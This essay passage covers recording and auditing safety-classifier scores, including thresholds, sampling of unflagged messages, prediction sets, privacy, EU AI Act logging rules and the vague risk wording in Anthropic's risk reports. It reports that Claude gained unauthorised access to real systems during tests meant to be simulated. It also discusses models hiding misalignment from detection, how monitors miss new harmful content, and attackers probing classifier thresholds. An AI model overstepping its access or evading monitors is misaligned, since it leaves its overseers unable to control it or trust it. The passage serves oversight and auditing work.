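The same records can show whether the threshold is wrong in general. Suppose the system blocked 400 messages in a month, and staff later judged all of them. Of the 250 that scored between 0.60 and 0.71, 9 were harmful. Of the 150 with higher scores, 30 were. A threshold of 0.71 would have let through 241 harmless messages, a gain of 241 units, and 9 harmful ones, a loss of 180, for a net gain of 61 units. An auditor with only the flags would see that 39 of the 400 messages, almost 10 percent, were harmful. That is above the break-even rate of 4.8 percent, so every block would appear justified.

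Records of blocked messages can't show what a lower threshold would have done, because the answer depends on messages that passed. Auditors therefore need scores for those messages too, and a way to find out which were harmful.

The classifier's version matters because the same score can mean different things in different versions. After every update, Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the new classifier, then collecting fresh harmless examples and scoring them before putting the classifier into use. They also warn that confirmed harmless examples aren't a random sample, because they come from messages that the system cleared automatically, analysts reviewed or customers vouched for. If most of them are messages the old classifier had already cleared, they will probably have unusually low scores. A threshold that looks safe on those examples will then cause more false alarms than expected.

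Outcomes are the hardest field to fill in. When the system blocks a message, no one can see what would have happened if it had passed, and users who appeal aren't typical of everyone whose messages are blocked. Staff can instead check a random sample of blocks against the written policy, which at least shows whether the system followed it. Detailed records also let a company test new rules on old cases, as OpenAI did when it concluded that its revised criteria would have led it to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account.

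### Checking what passed

A dashboard that counts blocked messages can look normal while harm gets through, because harmful messages that the classifier misses pass as ordinary traffic and don't change the count, as Sandoval and Topcu point out. They propose raising an alarm when the error rate estimated by the probes that check the classifier's verdicts stays high. In tests with ten kinds of harmful content that were absent from the probes' training data, this method detected all ten. But at the median alarm, the new content made up 11.5 percent of the traffic, so a much smaller campaign could go unnoticed for a long time.

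People therefore also need to check a random sample of unflagged messages, although they learn little from a small sample when harm is rare. In the million-message example, 989,110 messages were unflagged, and 100 of them were harmful. A sample of 1,000 would contain 0.1 harmful messages on average. If reviewers found none, the standard 95 percent upper limit on the harmful share would be 3 in 1,000, or almost 3,000 missed harmful messages.

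Recorded scores make the sample much more informative. Suppose 80 of the 100 missed messages are among the 20,000 that scored just below the threshold. A random sample of 1,000 from that group would contain four harmful messages on average. Since reviewers checked one message in 20, finding four would give an estimate of 80 in the whole group. Reviewers should still check some of the lower-scoring messages, because a classifier can give a harmful message a very low score. They need each message's chance of selection to combine the two samples correctly, so the record has to include it.

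Stored text also lets investigators search again when their first search misses something. In 2026 Anthropic looked for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. Because it had kept the transcripts and not only verdicts, it was then able to scan about 481 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and have Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

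A missing flag is also ambiguous, because the text may have scored low or never been scored. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier. Recording every text's score, however low, would make it easier to notice when a classifier has stopped running.

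### How many levels are enough

A flag carries one bit, while a three-bit score can distinguish eight levels. Engineers who detect faint signals have long known how much evidence each extra bit preserves, and the same mathematics applies when weak signs of harm are added up across many messages.

Suppose that scores for harmless users' messages follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Scores for harmful users' messages follow the same curve, shifted up by a small amount. Each exact score then adds evidence in proportion to its distance from the mean. After rounding, only the average of its category remains, so

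share of the evidence kept = 1 − variance within the categories.

The loss in Brier score came from this same within-category variance. With a single threshold at 0, the average scores on either side are about 0.80 and −0.80, so the share kept is 0.80 squared, or 64 percent. The table uses the best possible boundaries for two and three bits.

| What the system keeps | Share of evidence kept | Messages needed to match 100 exact scores |
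|---|---|---|
| One bit, with a threshold that flags 1% of harmless messages | 7% | about 1,390 |
| One bit, with the threshold in the middle | 64% | 157 |
| Two bits (four levels) | 88% | 113 |
| Three bits (eight levels) | 97% | 104 |

Recording three bits instead of one well-placed bit recovers about nine-tenths of the lost evidence. But setting a threshold too high loses far more evidence than using too few levels. This calculation doesn't apply to strong signals, which a high threshold preserves much better.

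There is little reason to round the stored score, since an exact number takes up only a few bytes. A user whose stakes are fixed needs to see no more levels than there are actions to choose from. Bista and colleagues' e-mail system, for example, has four actions and so needs only four levels.

When the doubt concerns which of several categories a message belongs to, the screen can show a *prediction set*, a list of labels that includes the right one with a guaranteed frequency. To build sets that are right at least 90 percent of the time, a developer could follow these steps:

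1. Take 999 labelled messages and note the probability that the classifier gave each one's correct label.
2. Sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and find the 900th. Suppose it is 0.20.
3. For each new message, list every label with a probability of at least 0.20.

If the classifier gives a message probabilities of 0.55 for fraud, 0.35 for harmless and 0.10 for weapons, the set of labels is "fraud or harmless". Another message might get only "harmless". A reviewer can see at once which message is in doubt and between which labels.

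The guarantee is an average over all messages, so it is weak when harm is rare. If one message in a thousand is harmful, a system that always lists only "harmless" is right 99.9 percent of the time and misses every harmful message. Choosing a separate cutoff for each label, using examples of that label, fixes this. It takes at least nine examples per label for 90 percent coverage and at least 99 for 99 percent, because with fewer the method can never leave the label out.

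A set of labels also loses detail, because it shows a label with a probability of 0.21 the same way as one with 0.79. Someone who would act on a 30 percent risk still needs the probability.

These guarantees hold only if new messages come from the same source as the labelled ones. Bista and colleagues explain how the limit on false alarms loosens when they don't. If no kind of legitimate e-mail, however defined, has become more than 2 percentage points more or less likely, a limit of 1 percent becomes 3 percent. Monitoring can warn of such a change but can't restore the original guarantee.

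### Reasons to show less

Exact scores help attackers find rewordings that get past a classifier. An operator can avoid this by showing scores to reviewers and auditors but not to users. The operator should also limit how often people can query the system, because someone who makes enough attempts can work out the threshold from the flags alone.

Token probabilities help rivals copy a model. A company training its own model on another model's output learns more from the probability of each possible token than from the chosen token alone. In 2024 researchers led by Nicholas Carlini used information about token probabilities from OpenAI's interface to recover the entire final layer of two of its small models for under 20 dollars. This is a reason to withhold token probabilities, but not to withhold a single calibrated probability that the answer is correct, which reveals much less about the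 model.

Providers differ in which scores and probabilities they make available. In 2025 OpenAI's moderation interface returned both a flag and a score for each category of harm. Google's Gemini interface reported the probability of harm in words, from "negligible" to "high". OpenAI and Google offered token probabilities for some models, while Anthropic's interface didn't. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can read all of its token probabilities.

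Privacy is a stronger objection because it applies to recording as well as showing. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and violent thoughts, and a thief or an abusive employee could misuse the same log an auditor needs. Deleting the text and keeping only the score reduces the danger, but then nobody can rescore the message with a better classifier or check whether the original score was right. A compromise is to keep scores for a long time, delete most texts early, and retain a small random sample of texts with stricter access controls. Some loss is unavoidable, since this policy would have made Anthropic's second search much less thorough.

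Reviewers also have limited attention. In an example from Bista and colleagues, a security team receives 50,000 e-mails a day, and an increase in the false positive rate from 1 to 1.5 percent adds about 250 needless reviews daily. A team with that workload won't read eight fields for every case. The tool can show reviewers the suggested action, probability, category and reason, and keep the rest a click away. Auditors mostly need the fields in a database rather than on a screen. Anything that could change the decision should be visible without a click, since few readers in the experiments with probability words ever opened the definitions.

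### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A safety filter on a general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside this category.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Under Articles 19 and 26, the companies that supply or use the systems must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 13 requires the systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and to come with instructions that describe their accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that human overseers can interpret the output correctly, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override it, and stop the system.

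None of these articles expressly requires a log to include a score or a threshold. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Their logs must include the times of use, the database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. An operator could meet this minimum without keeping any input that failed to match, which would leave an auditor no way to look for missed matches.

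Under the Act, these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Companies need to check which date now applies to their systems.

### What "low" means in Anthropic's risk reports

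AI companies also describe in words the risk that their models will contribute to a catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk from misaligned autonomous actions, roughly those that go against what the developers intended, at "very low, but not fully negligible". In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

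Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its main claims in similar words. For example, severe misalignment that appears in many situations and that the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from unknown misalignment of this widespread kind is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The claims have no percentages attached, although the argument has the form of a calculation. As Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains, the company divides each risk into three factors:

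expected harm = probability of misalignment × harm if it occurs × share of the harm not prevented.

Probabilities expressed in words are hard to multiply. On the American intelligence scale, "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent and "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. If a reader applies these ranges and treats "somewhat likely" as "likely", the product of the first and last factors is between 1 and 9 percent of the possible harm. Anthropic may well have much smaller probabilities in mind, but a reader can't tell from the words.

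The report supports "very unlikely" with four arguments, whose conclusions it rates "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they are independent. But much of the evidence also depends on the claim that models are unlikely to be very good at evading detection. Suppose the probability of severe misalignment is 20 percent before considering the evidence, and each argument halves the odds. Four independent arguments would reduce the probability to about 1.5 percent. If there is a 10 percent chance that all four are worthless because the model can hide its misalignment, the probability is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 20, or about 3.4 percent. If the report gave numbers, readers could calculate how much this dependence matters.

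Mowshowitz doubts that the company would notice misalignment. He points out that it didn't discover Claude's unintended internet access until events at OpenAI prompted a review of old transcripts.

The word "low" also combines an estimate of the risk with uncertainty about that estimate. According to Mowshowitz, the report's claims imply a "very low" risk, but the company chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. Suppose someone thinks the risk is 0.1 percent if the company's argument is sound and 2 percent if it isn't, with a 10 percent chance that it isn't. The overall probability is 0.29 percent. For a decision that can't wait, this is equivalent to a well-supported estimate of 0.29 percent. But the difference matters to someone deciding whether to pay for further investigation that could show whether the argument is sound.

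*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an outside review by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. The reviewers questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

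METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from AI doing research and development was "very low". METR had much greater access to data when it reviewed the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader who saw only "low" would miss this disagreement about the threshold.

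The agreement may be partly in wording only. If Anthropic put a risk at 0.1 percent and METR put it at 2 percent, both could honestly call it "low", just as Kent's colleagues agreed on "serious possibility" without agreeing on the odds. With numbers, readers could see such a difference and compare each estimate with the risk they were willing to accept. But nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes, so the numbers would be hard to calibrate, and a figure such as 0.3 percent could make a rough judgement look like a measurement.

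In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are currently too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra proposes that companies and outside investigators publish much more of the evidence behind their conclusions so that other scientists can judge it. Trade secrets limit how much they can publish. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, an AI platform, it explained its methods but didn't release its prompts or code. Even so, publishing the evidence would let readers question a company's estimate, whether it was given as a word or a number.
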